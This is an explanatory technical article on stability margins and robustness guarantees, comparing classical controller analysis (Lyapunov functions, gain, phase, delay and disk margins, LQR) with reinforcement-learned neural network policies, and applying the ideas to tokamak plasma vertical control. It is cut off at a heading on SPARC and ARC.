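# Stability margins and robustness guarantees: classical control compared with neural network policies

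## What do stability and robustness mean for a feedback controller?

Feedback control means steering a physical system by repeatedly measuring it and acting on the measurements. A thermostat does this with room temperature and an autopilot with the attitude of an aircraft. Good feedback holds a system near a wanted condition despite disturbances, and can do so even for a system that would run away if left alone, but bad feedback can make a harmless system oscillate or run away. Control engineers therefore want a controller to provide stability and robustness before they rely on it. Stability means, roughly, that the system settles back after a disturbance, and robustness means that it still does so when the real system differs from the model used to design the controller. For linear controllers, an established theory quantifies both properties. Some engineers now also use neural networks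 as controllers and train them by trial and error in simulation, but this training does not produce those measures of stability and robustness.

The plant is the system under control, or the mathematical model of it. Sensors measure the plant, actuators push on it, and the controller computes the push from the measurements. *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990) uses the example of the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose 10-metre mirror is made of 36 hexagonal segments. Wind, temperature and the changing direction of gravity disturb the mirror. Sensors in the gaps measure how far neighbouring segments are out of line, and three pistons behind each segment push it back. The connected plant and controller form a closed loop. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) explains that reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular because the plant and the controller affect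 each other, so the engineer has to analyse the loop as a whole.

### The simplest unstable plant

An equilibrium is a state in which the plant stays if nothing disturbs it. A pendulum has two, one hanging down and one balanced upright. Most plants obey nonlinear equations, but near an equilibrium a linear equation is usually a good approximation. Replacing the nonlinear equation with the linear one is called linearisation. For the upright pendulum, the pull of gravity depends on the sine of the angle, which is nearly equal to the angle when the angle is small. If the linear approximation is asymptotically stable or unstable (terms defined below), so is the original system near that equilibrium. Åström and Murray add that a controller that keeps the plant near its equilibrium also keeps the linear model accurate.

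The smallest example that shows anything is one equation:

dx/dt = a x + u

Here x is the deviation from equilibrium, u is the push from the actuator, and a is the growth rate. With no push, x grows as e^(at) whenever a is positive. If a is 3 per second, any deviation doubles about every 0.23 seconds.

Suppose the controller pushes against the deviation in proportion to its size, u = −k x, where k is the gain. Substituting gives dx/dt = −(k − a) x. If k exceeds a, the deviation decays. With a = 3 and k = 10, it halves about every tenth of a second. If k is smaller than a, the deviation still grows, but more slowly.

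The borderline case k = a shows the difference between stability and asymptotic stability. An equilibrium is stable if the state stays within any chosen distance of it, however small, provided the state starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it, which engineers nearly always want. When k = a, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0 and the deviation stays constant, so the equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable.

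Both definitions concern starting points near the equilibrium. For an unstable plant, the actuator usually determines how near the start must be. If the push cannot exceed U in either direction, the plant's own growth outweighs the largest available push once |x| is larger than U/a, and the state escapes. With a = 3 and U = 6, the state returns to zero from x = 1.9 but not from x = 2.1. The set of starting states that return is the region of attraction, here −2 < x < 2. Neither raising k nor using any other controller would enlarge it, because the actuator sets the limit. If the plant is stable on its own (a negative), the same controller with the same limit returns the state to zero from any starting point.

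### Lyapunov functions

The one-line plant has an exact solution, so we can tell from the solution whether it is stable. Most nonlinear plants have no solution that we can write down. Lyapunov's method can establish stability without one. It generalises the argument that a swinging pendulum must end up at rest, whatever its exact motion, because friction drains its energy.

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. For the example, try V = x². By the chain rule,

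dV/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2(k − a) x²

This is negative for every x other than zero exactly when k exceeds a. The calculation recovers the earlier condition without solving the equation.

The method also gives the region of attraction. When the actuator is at its limit and x is positive, dV/dt = 2x(a x − U), which is negative while x < U/a. Since V falls everywhere inside −U/a < x < U/a, a trajectory that starts there can never leave. In general, any bounded set V ≤ c on which V falls everywhere except at the equilibrium lies within the region of attraction.

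The method is hard because dV/dt must be negative everywhere in the region. For linear plants, a standard matrix equation produces a suitable V whenever one exists. For nonlinear plants, someone has to propose a V and then show that it meets this condition at every state. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, considers a numerical shortcut, evaluating V and its derivative at a large number of sample points. That can work, but extending the result to the states between the points requires a further assumption about smoothness.

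### Robustness needs a set of plants

Calling a controller robust is incomplete without further detail, because robustness, as Doyle and colleagues define it, requires "a controller, a set of plants, and some characteristic of the system". Here the characteristic is stability, and the set of plants is the uncertainty set. A controller is robustly stable if the closed loop is stable for every plant in that set. The task in specifying the set is to "clarify what we know about what we don't know" (Schuster, 2023, *Uncertainty and Robustness for SISO Systems*).

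With k = 10, the example is stable for every a below 10, which is a complete robustness statement. The same V = x² proves stability for all of these plants, because it decreases for each of them. Tedrake applies the same method to a nonlinear plant, dx/dt = −x + αx³, where α lies between 3/4 and 3/2. If α were known to be 1, the region of attraction would be |x| < 1. The function V = x²/2 decreases for every α in the range only while |x| is below about 0.82, so uncertainty about α shrinks the guaranteed region by nearly a fifth.

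The stability guarantee also depends on how an engineer describes the set of possible plants. Engineers often choose a nominal plant and allow any error up to a given size. Doyle and colleagues set this as an exercise for the one-line plant with a gain of 10. The loop is stable for any a below 10, but with a = 0 as the nominal plant, the standard test guarantees stability only for a between −10 and 10. The set limits the size of the error but not its sign, so if it contains a = −50, it also contains a = +50, which this controller cannot stabilize. With a = −100 as the nominal plant, the guaranteed range for the same loop is −210 to 10. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems* calls such methods conservative to the extent that the set includes plants that cannot occur.

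Conservatism wastes performance, but leaving out the plant that actually occurs is worse, and intuition is a poor guide to which omissions matter. Two examples from Åström and Murray, adapted to the one-line plant, show this. Take k = 100 and compare a = −1 with a = +1. Without control, the first plant settles and the second diverges, yet in closed loop they decay at rates of 101 and 99 and behave almost identically. Now keep a = −1 and add two small lags, each with a time constant of 25 milliseconds, between the command and its effect. Without control, the plant responds to a step almost exactly as before, but in closed loop it is unstable. A proof of stability for every a below 100 may seem to leave a generous allowance, but it doesn't cover this case because no plant in that set has a lag.

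No model is exact, so Doyle and colleagues accept that a "leap of faith" always remains between a design that works on the model and one that works on the machine. An uncertainty set makes the leap smaller and specifies which modeling errors the design accounts for.

### Neural policies

A policy is any rule that maps measurements to control actions. The rule u = −k x is a policy with one adjustable number, k, and the design equation k = a + r gives the value that makes deviations decay at rate r. A neural policy computes u with a neural network, which forms weighted sums of the measurements, passes them through a fixed nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. Its adjustable numbers are the weights, and there are often thousands or more.

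Engineers usually set the network's weights by reinforcement learning. A simulator starts the plant in some state, and the policy controls it for a while. A reward function scores the run, for instance by subtracting x² at every time step. The learning algorithm then changes the weights slightly, in a direction that should raise the score, and the cycle repeats many times. The engineers then freeze the weights and load the network onto the real controller.

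A recent example is EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak, which is a compact machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a policy trained on a simplified plasma model. The policy acts 1,000 times a second and needs the plasma current and the position of the plasma's centre in real time. The actuators are magnet coils, including a fast pair inside the vessel that suppresses vertical runaway of the plasma. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, to control that vertical motion.

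This procedure scores a controller on its simulated runs and has no explicit stability requirement. Stable loops tend to score well, so training often produces one. But *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out that training uses a finite collection of samples, whereas stability has to hold over a continuous domain.

Suppose a neural policy u = π(x) controls the one-line plant. For V = x² to decrease, π(x) must be below −ax for every positive x and above −ax for every negative x. Linear theory still applies near the equilibrium, where the slope of π replaces −k, but it does not constrain the curve farther out, where the shape depends on training. An engineer can check the condition by plotting π if there is only one measurement, but with twenty measurements, even a grid of ten values for each has 10²⁰ points, too many to check.

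*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (2025) goes further and calls analytical stability criteria for controllers based on neural networks or reinforcement learning either difficult or impossible to find. "Impossible" is fair for a single formula, like k > a, that covers every network, but it is too strong in general, because it may still be possible to check a particular network once its weights are fixed.

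### Certificates, measured margins and successful runs

A certificate is a mathematical proof, which others can check, that a property holds for every state or plant in a stated set. The calculation with V = x² is a small example. Neural policies can have certificates too. The procedure in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) trains a network first, then fixes its weights and looks for a solution to a set of matrix inequalities. If a solution exists, the guarantee holds no matter which algorithm trained the network. If the procedure doesn't find one, the network may still be stable, because the test is sufficient but not necessary. A certificate doesn't cover plants outside the stated set, such as the one with two 25-millisecond lags.

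Engineers can also ask how far a working loop is from instability. A margin is the amount of a specific change, such as extra gain or delay, that the loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. Engineers can calculate it from a model, or measure it by injecting a small test signal into the running loop and recording the response. MathWorks' *Assessing Gain and Phase Margins* shows why it is not enough to know that a loop is stable. Its example loop is stable at both the nominal gain and twice that gain, but doubling the gain reduces the phase margin (the extra phase lag that the loop tolerates) from about 45 degrees to under 9, and the response begins to ring. A measurement on hardware also includes lags that the model left out. It rules out instability only from the tested kind of change, near the tested operating point, and for small signals. It cannot rule out the state leaving the region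 of attraction after a large disturbance. In the one-line plant, the small-signal margins are the same whether the actuator limit U is 6 or 0.06, though the region of attraction differs by a factor of a hundred.

The usual evidence for a neural policy is a record of successful runs, in simulation or on the machine. This evidence is statistical. After 300 independent runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, as long as future conditions come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Such a record rules out gross errors and frequent failures but not rare ones, and a count of successes gives almost no information about how close the loop is to instability. With a = 3, gains of 3.5 and 10 both bring x back to zero every time. If a drifts to 4, the loop with a gain of 3.5 diverges, while the loop with a gain of 10 hardly changes. An engineer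 who had looked at the traces might have noticed how slowly x came back at the lower gain, but the count of successes would be the same for both. Runs on hardware do test the actual plant, including whatever its model omits, which no proof about a model can do.

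## What do gain, phase, delay and disk margins guarantee?

Gain, phase, delay and disk margins each measure how much of one kind of error a loop can tolerate. All four can be calculated for the simple plant dx/dt = ax + u. From here on, its controller is u = −kx with k = 2a, which is twice the gain at the stability boundary.

### The loop transfer function and the Nyquist criterion

All four margins come from the frequency response. If you feed a sine wave into a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, larger or smaller and shifted in time. The ratio of output to input amplitude is the gain at that frequency, and the shift, in degrees of a cycle, is the phase. A complex number can represent both, with the gain as its length and the phase as its angle.

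A transfer function is the formula that gives this number at every frequency. To get it from a linear differential equation, replace d/dt by s, solve for output divided by input, and set s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second. For the one-line plant, sx = ax + u gives x/u = 1/(s − a). (An unstable plant never settles by itself, but the formula still holds, and engineers can measure the response with the loop closed.) The loop transfer function L is the plant's transfer function times the controller's, so it describes what one trip round the loop does to a signal, leaving out the minus sign of the feedback:

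L(s) = 2a / (s − a)

If the loop transfer function L equals −1 at some frequency, a sine wave at that frequency passes around the negative feedback loop and returns unchanged, so it continues with no input. This is the boundary between decaying and growing oscillations, so the margins measure, in different ways, how far L stays from −1.

Engineers use the Nyquist criterion to determine whether a closed loop is stable, because distance from −1 alone doesn't show this. The criterion uses the curve that L(jω) traces in the complex plane as ω runs from minus to plus infinity. The closed loop is stable if the net number of anticlockwise encirclements of −1 equals the number of unstable poles of L, which are values of s with positive real part at which L becomes infinite. Here L has one unstable pole, at s = a, and the curve is a circle of radius 1 centred on −1, traced once anticlockwise, so the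 closed loop is stable.

### Gain, phase and delay

Multiplying the loop gain by a factor g stretches the circle until it spans −2g to 0. It still encloses −1 as long as g is above 1/2. The gain may therefore halve or rise without limit. The lower limit is the earlier condition that k must exceed a. One of the worked loops from MathWorks also contains an unstable plant, and it loses stability at −9.35 dB and at +10.6 dB, that is, when the gain falls to 0.34 or rises to 3.4 times its nominal value. (A factor g is 20 log₁₀ g decibels, so 6 dB is a factor of two.)

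The phase margin is measured at the crossover frequency, where the gain of L is one. In the example, this frequency is √3·a. The phase there is −120 degrees, and −1 lies at −180 degrees, so the loop stays stable with any extra lag below 60 degrees.

A pure delay of τ seconds does not change the gain but adds a phase lag of ωτ radians at frequency ω. The delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency, which here is (π/3)/(√3·a), or about 0.605/a. For a growth rate a of 100 per second, that is about 6 milliseconds. If a loop has several crossovers, its delay margin is the smallest of the values calculated at each one.

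Phase margin and delay margin can move in opposite directions. With k = 10a, the gain can fall to a tenth of its value before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is 84 degrees, both better than before. But the crossover rises to nearly 10a, and the delay margin shrinks to 0.148/a, or 1.5 milliseconds. This also explains why two 25-millisecond lags destabilised the stable plant from the previous section at a gain of 100. Its gain margin was infinite and its phase margin about 91 degrees, but its delay margin was only 16 milliseconds.

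A small delay also makes the infinite gain margin finite. If the loop with k = 2a contains a delay of 0.1/a, a sixth of the delay it can tolerate, it goes unstable when its gain rises to about 7.5 times its original value. Every physical loop has some lag, so only a model can have an infinite gain margin.

### When gain and phase change together

A real plant can differ from its model in both gain and phase at once. The loop in the running example is stable exactly when g cos φ exceeds 1/2, where g is the gain relative to its nominal value and φ is the added phase lag. Losing 40 per cent of the gain therefore reduces the tolerable lag from 60 degrees to 34. This loop tolerates combined errors fairly well, but good separate gain and phase margins don't guarantee that every loop will.

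A loop can have large gain and phase margins and still be destabilised by small simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) give a seventh-order example in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*. Its phase margin is 45 degrees, and its gain can vary from 0.2 to 2.1 times nominal. Evaluating their formula for the loop's frequency response near 2.35 radians per second gives a point only 0.12 from −1, in a direction that changing gain or phase alone does not test. Increasing the gain by 10 per cent and adding 5 degrees of lag is enough to destabilise the loop. Hand-designed controllers seldom had enough adjustable parts for this to happen. Seiler and colleagues warn that an automatic optimiser working over a rich class of controllers can raise both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to joint changes.

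The disk margin closes this gap by testing joint changes directly. Multiply L by a complex number f, whose length is the gain change and whose angle is the phase change, and let f range over

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), for every complex δ with |δ| < α

A real δ gives a pure gain change, an imaginary δ a pure phase change, and everything else a mixture. These values of f fill a disk around 1. The disk margin is the largest α for which the closed loop is stable for every f in the disk. A single formula gives it:

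α = 1 / (largest value of |S(jω) − 1/2| over all frequencies), where S = 1/(1 + L)

A disk margin of α guarantees that the closed loop stays stable if the gain alone changes by any factor between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α), or if the phase alone changes by up to 2 arctan(α/2).

In the running example S = (s − a)/(s + a), and |S − 1/2| is largest at zero frequency, where it is 3/2. So α is 2/3, which guarantees gain factors from 0.5 to 2 and 37 degrees of phase. The true margins are larger, with no upper limit on the gain and 60 degrees of phase. The guarantee is weaker because this disk treats increases and decreases of gain alike, so its size is limited by the nearest instability, which occurs when the gain is halved. A skewed disk, which allows larger increases than decreases, recovers the exact region. For the seventh-order loop the same formula gives an α of about 0.13, which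 guarantees gain changes of only 12 or 13 per cent and 7 degrees of phase and correctly indicates that the loop is fragile.

The factor f can vary with frequency, so it can represent dynamics that the model left out, provided that the frequency response of f stays inside the disk. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) extends the definition to nonlinear and time-varying errors, so that it applies when the controller is a neural network.

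How much margin is enough depends on the frequencies at which the loop operates. Seiler and colleagues plot measured responses of many hard disk drives against a simple design model. The model fits well up to 2 or 3 radians per second (on a rescaled frequency axis), but above that the responses scatter in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45 degrees might be enough for a loop that crosses over below that point, but it would be too little for a faster loop on the same drives. Plotting the disk margin at each frequency is therefore more informative than quoting only its minimum.

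### The peak of the sensitivity function

The function S in the disk-margin formula is the sensitivity function, the factor by which feedback scales a disturbance in the measured output. Engineers therefore use it to assess performance as well as stability. Since |S| = 1/|1 + L|, the peak M of |S| is the inverse of the shortest distance from the Nyquist curve to −1. European engineers often call that distance the modulus margin.

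A limit on M, the peak of |S|, guarantees both a gain margin and a phase margin. The loop stays stable when its gain is multiplied by any factor between M/(M + 1) and M/(M − 1), and the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2M)). A peak of 2 therefore guarantees stability for gain factors from 0.67 to 2 and a phase margin of at least 29 degrees. In the running example |S| is 1 at every frequency, while the seventh-order loop has a peak of about 8.

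### Guarantees over a set of plants

The disk margin is a special case of the small-gain theorem. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal. If two stable systems are connected in a loop and the product of their gains is below one, the loop is stable because every signal shrinks on each trip around it. To apply the theorem, an engineer redraws the uncertain loop as a known system M connected to an unknown error Δ of limited size. The guarantee then covers every Δ within that limit.

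The previous section's "standard test", which proves the loop with a gain of 10 stable only for a between −10 and 10, is an application of this theorem. With a = 0 as the nominal plant, the known part of the loop is 1/(s + 10). Its gain peaks at 1/10, so the product of that gain and |a| stays below one while |a| is below 10.

More often the error is relative, meaning that the true plant is the model times (1 + δ), where δ may vary with frequency. The known part is then T = L/(1 + L), up to a sign. In the running example T peaks at 2, so the loop tolerates any stable relative error below 50 per cent. This bound is exact, because a constant error of −50 per cent halves the gain, which brings the loop to its stability limit. For delays, the theorem is conservative. A delay of τ amounts to a relative error of at most ωτ, and the product of this error and |T| stays below one for delays up to 0.5/a,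 about a sixth less than the true limit of 0.605/a. However, the proof also covers delays that fluctuate between zero and 0.5/a, which the ordinary delay margin does not.

H-infinity design uses this test to choose the controller. The H-infinity norm of a stable system is its peak gain over all frequencies. The engineer specifies how large the relative error may be at each frequency, as a weight W that usually grows with frequency. An optimiser then searches for the controller that minimises the peak of |WT|, usually with a limit on S for performance. If that peak is below one, the loop is stable for every plant in the set. In the one-line plant, raising k lowers the peak of T, which is k/(k − a), but also extends T to higher frequencies, where the model is worst. Because the peak always stays above 1, no gain keeps the loop stable under a relative error of 100 per cent at zero frequency,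 which would amount to disconnecting the actuator. When no controller gets the weighted peak below one, the engineer has to learn more about the plant or ask for less performance.

With several actuators and sensors, testing one loop at a time can mislead as badly as testing gain and phase separately. Seiler and colleagues use a simplified spinning satellite with two inputs. With one loop left at its nominal setting, the other tolerates any positive gain and 90 degrees of phase. But a 10 per cent reduction in one input and a 10 per cent increase in the other destabilise the satellite. The algebra shows how. If the relative errors in the two gains are ε₁ and ε₂, stability requires

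1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + 101 ε₁ε₂ > 0

The last term is zero when either error is zero, so testing one loop at a time does not reveal its effect. With errors of −0.1 and +0.1, the left side is −0.01.

A small-gain test on the whole satellite would detect this, but it also allows errors that mix the two channels in ways that cannot occur. *The Generalized Nyquist Criterion and Robustness Margins with Applications* (Emami-Naeini and Kosut, 2012) calls margin estimates from such overall gains "usually very conservative". The structured singular value, μ, takes into account which errors are possible. At each frequency, μ is the inverse of the size of the smallest set of separate errors, one per channel, that puts the loop on the border of instability. The inverse of the peak of μ is the disk margin for simultaneous, independent changes. For the satellite it is about 0.1, which corresponds to gain changes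 of roughly 10 per cent in both inputs. Computing μ exactly is hard, so software computes upper and lower bounds, and the guarantee is based on the upper bound.

### The LQR guarantee

All the margins so far come from checking a finished design. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, comes with margins before anyone checks. It is the linear state feedback that minimises a quadratic cost, which for the one-line plant is the integral of qx² + ru², where q and r set the price of deviation and of control effort. The minimising gain is

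k = a + √(a² + q/r)

As q shrinks to zero, k falls to 2a. The running example is therefore the limiting LQR design, the one that cares only about effort and does just enough to stabilise the plant. For any q,

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + (q/r) / (ω² + a²)

The right side is never below 1, so the Nyquist curve never enters the circle of radius 1 around −1. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace the general form of this inequality to Kalman. The inequality implies that the loop stays stable when the gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, and that the phase margin is at least 60 degrees and the disk margin at least 2/3. The running example's curve runs along the circle and meets all three bounds exactly.

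Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* credits Safonov and Athans (1977) with extending the guarantee to plants with several inputs. If the cost function penalizes each input separately, with no cross terms, the loop stays stable even when every channel changes at once, each either in gain by its own factor above one half or in phase by up to 60 degrees. The problem in the satellite example therefore can't arise under this condition.

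LQR's guarantee holds only if the controller measures every state of the plant, acts in continuous time and applies the optimal gain with no unmodelled lag, and if the changes occur at the plant's input. A digital controller that updates at intervals has smaller margins. If the controller has to estimate the states from noisy measurements (the LQG design in Doyle's title), there is no guarantee. The margins are also measured from the model, so an error in the growth rate uses up part of them. LQR doesn't guarantee any particular delay margin either, because a high penalty on deviation raises the gain, which reduces the tolerable delay, as it did with k = 10a.

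### What engineers require in practice

Aerospace specifications set minimum values for these margins. The best known come from the US military specification MIL-F-9490D, whose text appears with commentary in Boeing's *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (1975). The Department of Defense's *Flight Control Systems* (2008) replaced MIL-F-9490D and directs new designs to an industry standard, SAE AS94900. For airliners, the FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) gives figures as non-binding guidance. Figures for launch vehicles and spacecraft appear in NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations* (2022) and in ECSS's *Control performance* (2008), a standard that European space agencies and industry wrote jointly.

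| Source | Where it applies | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Military aircraft, motions below 0.06 Hz | ±4.5 dB | ±30° |
| Boeing | Military aircraft, 0.06 Hz to the first structural vibration | ±6 dB | ±45° |
| Boeing | Military aircraft, above the first structural vibration | ±8 dB | ±60° |
| FAA | Airliners, structural vibrations | 6 dB | ±60° |
| NASA | Launch vehicles, rigid-body motion, nominal model | 6 dB | 30° |
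| NASA | Launch vehicles, rigid-body motion, varied parameters | 3 dB | 20° |
| ECSS | Spacecraft, "classical" values | 6 dB | 30° |

The military figures apply at normal operating speeds. At the aircraft's limit speed, the margins in the middle row drop to 4.5 dB and 30 degrees, and at 15 per cent above that speed the loop need only be stable at its nominal gain and phase. The required margins increase with frequency because the models become less accurate.

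Boeing describes these numbers as within the range of earlier successful procurements and as the minimum for largely trouble-free service. They are not derived from a theorem. The margins have to cover modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear, faulty maintenance and the small modifications that accumulate over an aircraft's life. In one missed interaction that Boeing describes, engineers had just installed a new autopilot in a B-52 when the control column began to oscillate at 4.2 Hz during ground testing. The motion grew until the autopilot disconnected itself. The engineers fixed the problem by reducing the loop gain near that frequency and moving a force sensor.

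The military text requires gain changes at nominal phase and phase changes at nominal gain, in one control path at a time. The FAA guidance also treats gain and phase separately, one loop at a time. A loop can therefore satisfy either document and still fail in the ways described above. For instance, the fragile seventh-order loop of Seiler and colleagues would satisfy a requirement of ±6 dB and 45 degrees.

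ECSS calls the traditional rule of 6 dB gain margin and 30 degrees phase margin insufficient, ambiguous or even inappropriate in many practical situations. For single loops, it requires the modulus margin by default in addition to those two. The "classical" limit on the sensitivity peak is 6 dB, a factor of two, which the seventh-order loop far exceeds at about 18 dB. The standard also requires engineers to list the uncertain physical parameters, with a range for each, and to demonstrate the margins over the resulting set. Engineers may divide this set in two, with full margins over the likely range and reduced margins over a wider range in which the spacecraft must still be safe.

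## How are classical controllers of tokamak position and shape designed and checked?

The vertical position of a tokamak plasma behaves much like the one-line unstable plant of the previous sections. Tokamaks run plasmas that are taller than they are wide because greater elongation (the ratio of height to width) raises the achievable plasma current and improves confinement. To stretch the plasma, coils above and below it carry current in the same direction as the plasma. Parallel currents attract, so the coils pull on the plasma from both ends, and the pulls cancel halfway between them. If the plasma drifts down, the lower coils pull harder and the upper ones more weakly, so the drift speeds up. Unless the control system stops the drift, the plasma hits the wall, which ends the discharge (a single run of the machine) and puts large heat loads and magnetic forces on the structure.

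### How the vessel wall slows the instability

The metal vessel around a plasma slows its movement much more than the plasma's own inertia does, because a plasma has almost no mass. When the plasma moves, it induces currents in the vessel wall that push it back. But the wall has electrical resistance, so the plasma slowly moves away as these currents decay.

A model with a single wall circuit is enough to show this. Let z be the plasma's displacement and I the current induced in the wall, whose inductance is M and resistance R. Moving the plasma by a metre changes the magnetic flux through the wall circuit by p, and by symmetry an ampere in the wall exerts a force p on the plasma. The shaping coils add a destabilising force of f per metre of displacement. Since the plasma has no appreciable mass, the forces balance at every moment, while Faraday's law governs the current:

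f z + p I = 0

M dI/dt + p dz/dt + R I = 0

Eliminating z leaves dI/dt = γI, with the growth rate

γ = R / (p²/f − M) = 1 / (m τ), where τ = M/R and m = p²/(fM) − 1

Here τ is the wall time, the time that induced currents take to decay. A wall without resistance would oppose the motion with a force of p²/M per metre, and m, which engineers call the stability margin, compares that force with the destabilising one. Unlike a gain or phase margin, m describes the plasma and the wall without a controller. At m = 0 even a perfectly conducting wall could not hold the plasma, and the motion becomes far too fast for any power supply to counteract.

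In *Experimental vertical stability studies for ITER performance and design guidance*, Humphreys, Casper and colleagues use the same two equations with matrices in place of single numbers, typically for 30 to 100 coils and pieces of wall. Every pattern of current in the model decays by itself except one. The growth rate of that pattern corresponds to *a* in the one-line plant, and the coil voltages are the inputs.

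Growth rates vary widely between machines and between plasmas in the same machine. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) gives sample values of 5 to 20 per second for ITER, the large international machine in France, about 20 for KSTAR in South Korea, 30 to 120 for NSTX-U at Princeton and 100 to 400 for DIII-D in San Diego. Large machines and thick walls give slower growth. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that hardware and software delays should be 30 to 100 times shorter than the growth time 1/γ.

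### A worked design for NSTX-U

The same tutorial designs a vertical controller for NSTX-U from start to finish. It begins with one equilibrium, a plasma with an elongation of 1.9 and a current of 600 kA. A code linearises the equations around this equilibrium and returns the matrices of the circuit model. The model has one unstable eigenvalue, 84 per second, so a displacement grows by a factor of e in 12 milliseconds. The slowest wall currents take about 25 milliseconds to decay. The wall slows the plasma's motion and also delays the field of any coil outside it, so this decay time also limits how fast the control coils can act.

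The next step is to choose the coils. Driving opposite currents through a coil above the plasma and its twin below produces a radial field, which pushes the plasma up or down. NSTX-U originally used only the PF3 pair for this, and the design starts from that pair. A proportional-derivative controller sets the voltage to k_p times the plasma's displacement plus k_d times its velocity. The velocity term makes the controller react earlier, which partly compensates for the delay as the field passes through the vessel.

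Two numbers give rough values for the gains k_p and k_d. Around this equilibrium, the radial field needed to hold the plasma grows by 0.0188 tesla per metre of displacement. One volt on the coil pair, held for the 12-millisecond growth time, produces about two millionths of a tesla. Dividing the first number by the second gives roughly 9,000 volts per metre for k_p, and Wai and colleagues use 8,700. Dividing k_p by the growth rate gives k_d, which is 104 volts for each metre per second of velocity. With these gains, when the plasma is 1 cm off and moving away at its natural rate of 0.84 metres per second, each term contributes about 87 volts, while the supplies can deliver 2,000.

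The engineer then adds 0.1 milliseconds of delay to the model for the sensors and power supplies, and draws the Nyquist curve. The loop is already stable, but its phase margin is only 21 degrees, and the plasma overshoots by about 80 per cent after a step command. Adjusting the gains raises the margin to 34 degrees and cuts the overshoot to 50 per cent. Wai and colleagues then let two further coil pairs contribute at 20 to 30 per cent of full use. On a representative equilibrium, this raises the phase margin from 32 to 38 degrees and requires only a software change. Delay matters more than either adjustment. At a delay of 1 millisecond, the overshoot exceeds 100 per cent, and they expect that such a controller would almost certainly be unstable in practice. They recommend always including a delay when testing stability, because leaving it out often produces loops that are stable only in the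 model.

The last step is to repeat the tests over many equilibria, because the growth rate and the response to the coils change during a discharge. The tutorial recommends optimising the gains against a variety of equilibria and scenarios, though its own worked example tunes them on only one equilibrium. It partly compensates with nonlinear simulations of whole discharges. In one simulation, the controller holds a plasma at an elongation of 2.3, the highest that NSTX-U has reached. Simulations that attempted higher elongations lost vertical control. The new design has run only in simulation.

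### Which numbers count as good enough?

Wai and colleagues judge a vertical controller by three tests: whether the linear model is stable in closed loop, the phase margin, and the largest sudden vertical jump from which the controller can bring the plasma back. A phase margin below 30 degrees means marginal operation, and one above 60 degrees means robust operation. The tuned NSTX-U loop has a phase margin of 34 degrees, which would pass the classical 30-degree rule for spacecraft but fail the 45-degree requirement that covers most motions of a military aircraft. The three tests include neither a gain margin nor a disk margin, so a loop could pass them and still be fragile when gain and phase change together.

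The third test covers the limits of the power supplies, which no small-signal margin includes. Humphreys and colleagues define it by a thought experiment. Switch the control off, let the plasma drift some distance, then command full voltage against the motion. The largest drift that the supplies can still reverse is the maximum controllable displacement, which engineers write ΔZmax. It is the tokamak version of the region of attraction −U/a < x < U/a in the one-line plant, except that a coil's inductance prevents its current from jumping to full strength. Suppose that the push starts only after a delay T and then ramps up at a rate r, with no ceiling. Solving dx/dt = ax − rt shows that the state returns only if it starts below

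(r / a²) e^(−aT)

In this simple model, doubling the growth rate cuts the recoverable displacement to a quarter, or to less if there is a delay.

To compare machines, engineers divide ΔZmax by the minor radius, which is half the width of the plasma. *ITER Vertical Stability Guidance from Multi-machine Experiments* puts the minimum for robustness in operating machines at 4 per cent. Wai and colleagues use a finer scale, on which 2 per cent means loss of vertical control, 4 per cent marginal operation, more than 5 per cent safe operation and more than 10 per cent robust operation. Humphreys and colleagues found that ITER's original control circuit, which used four large superconducting coils outside the vessel, could correct a displacement of only about 4 cm in one simulated plasma, or 2 per cent of the minor radius. The remedies they discuss include fast copper coils inside the vessel, whose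 field does not have to pass through the wall.

These thresholds summarise what has happened on existing machines, so they are useful evidence but fall far short of a mathematical proof. Disturbances and sensor noise are hard to predict from models, so Humphreys and colleagues took them from five operating tokamaks and asked what ITER would need to match those machines.

The phase margin and ΔZmax can give very different pictures of a controller's robustness. For the NSTX-U design, the calculated ΔZmax is 30 cm or more because the supplies are powerful. Wai and colleagues call this figure too optimistic by itself, since it doesn't reflect how sensitive the loop is to modelling errors, poor tuning or errors in the measured plasma position. The phase margin, which is 34 degrees, partly reflects that sensitivity.

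A pass mark is harder to set for the stability margin m, because the lowest workable value depends on a machine's coils and power supplies. According to Humphreys and colleagues, TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, has operated down to a margin of about 0.10, DIII-D to 0.16 and Alcator C-Mod, at MIT, only to 0.26. They therefore suggest dividing a plasma's margin by the lowest value its machine can handle. Designers still quote the inverse of m, which is roughly the growth rate times the wall time. The design study *Compact Experimental Negative TriAngUlarity Reactor (CENTAUR)* (2026) reports an inverse of 0.36, against a usual target of at most 1.5, and a recoverable displacement of 14.5 per cent of the minor radius. *Yinsen* (2026), a design for a fusion reactor on a ship, uses ΔZmax as its critical measure and requires recovery from 5 to 10 cm, partly because the ship's motion could displace the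 plasma.

### SPARC and ARC

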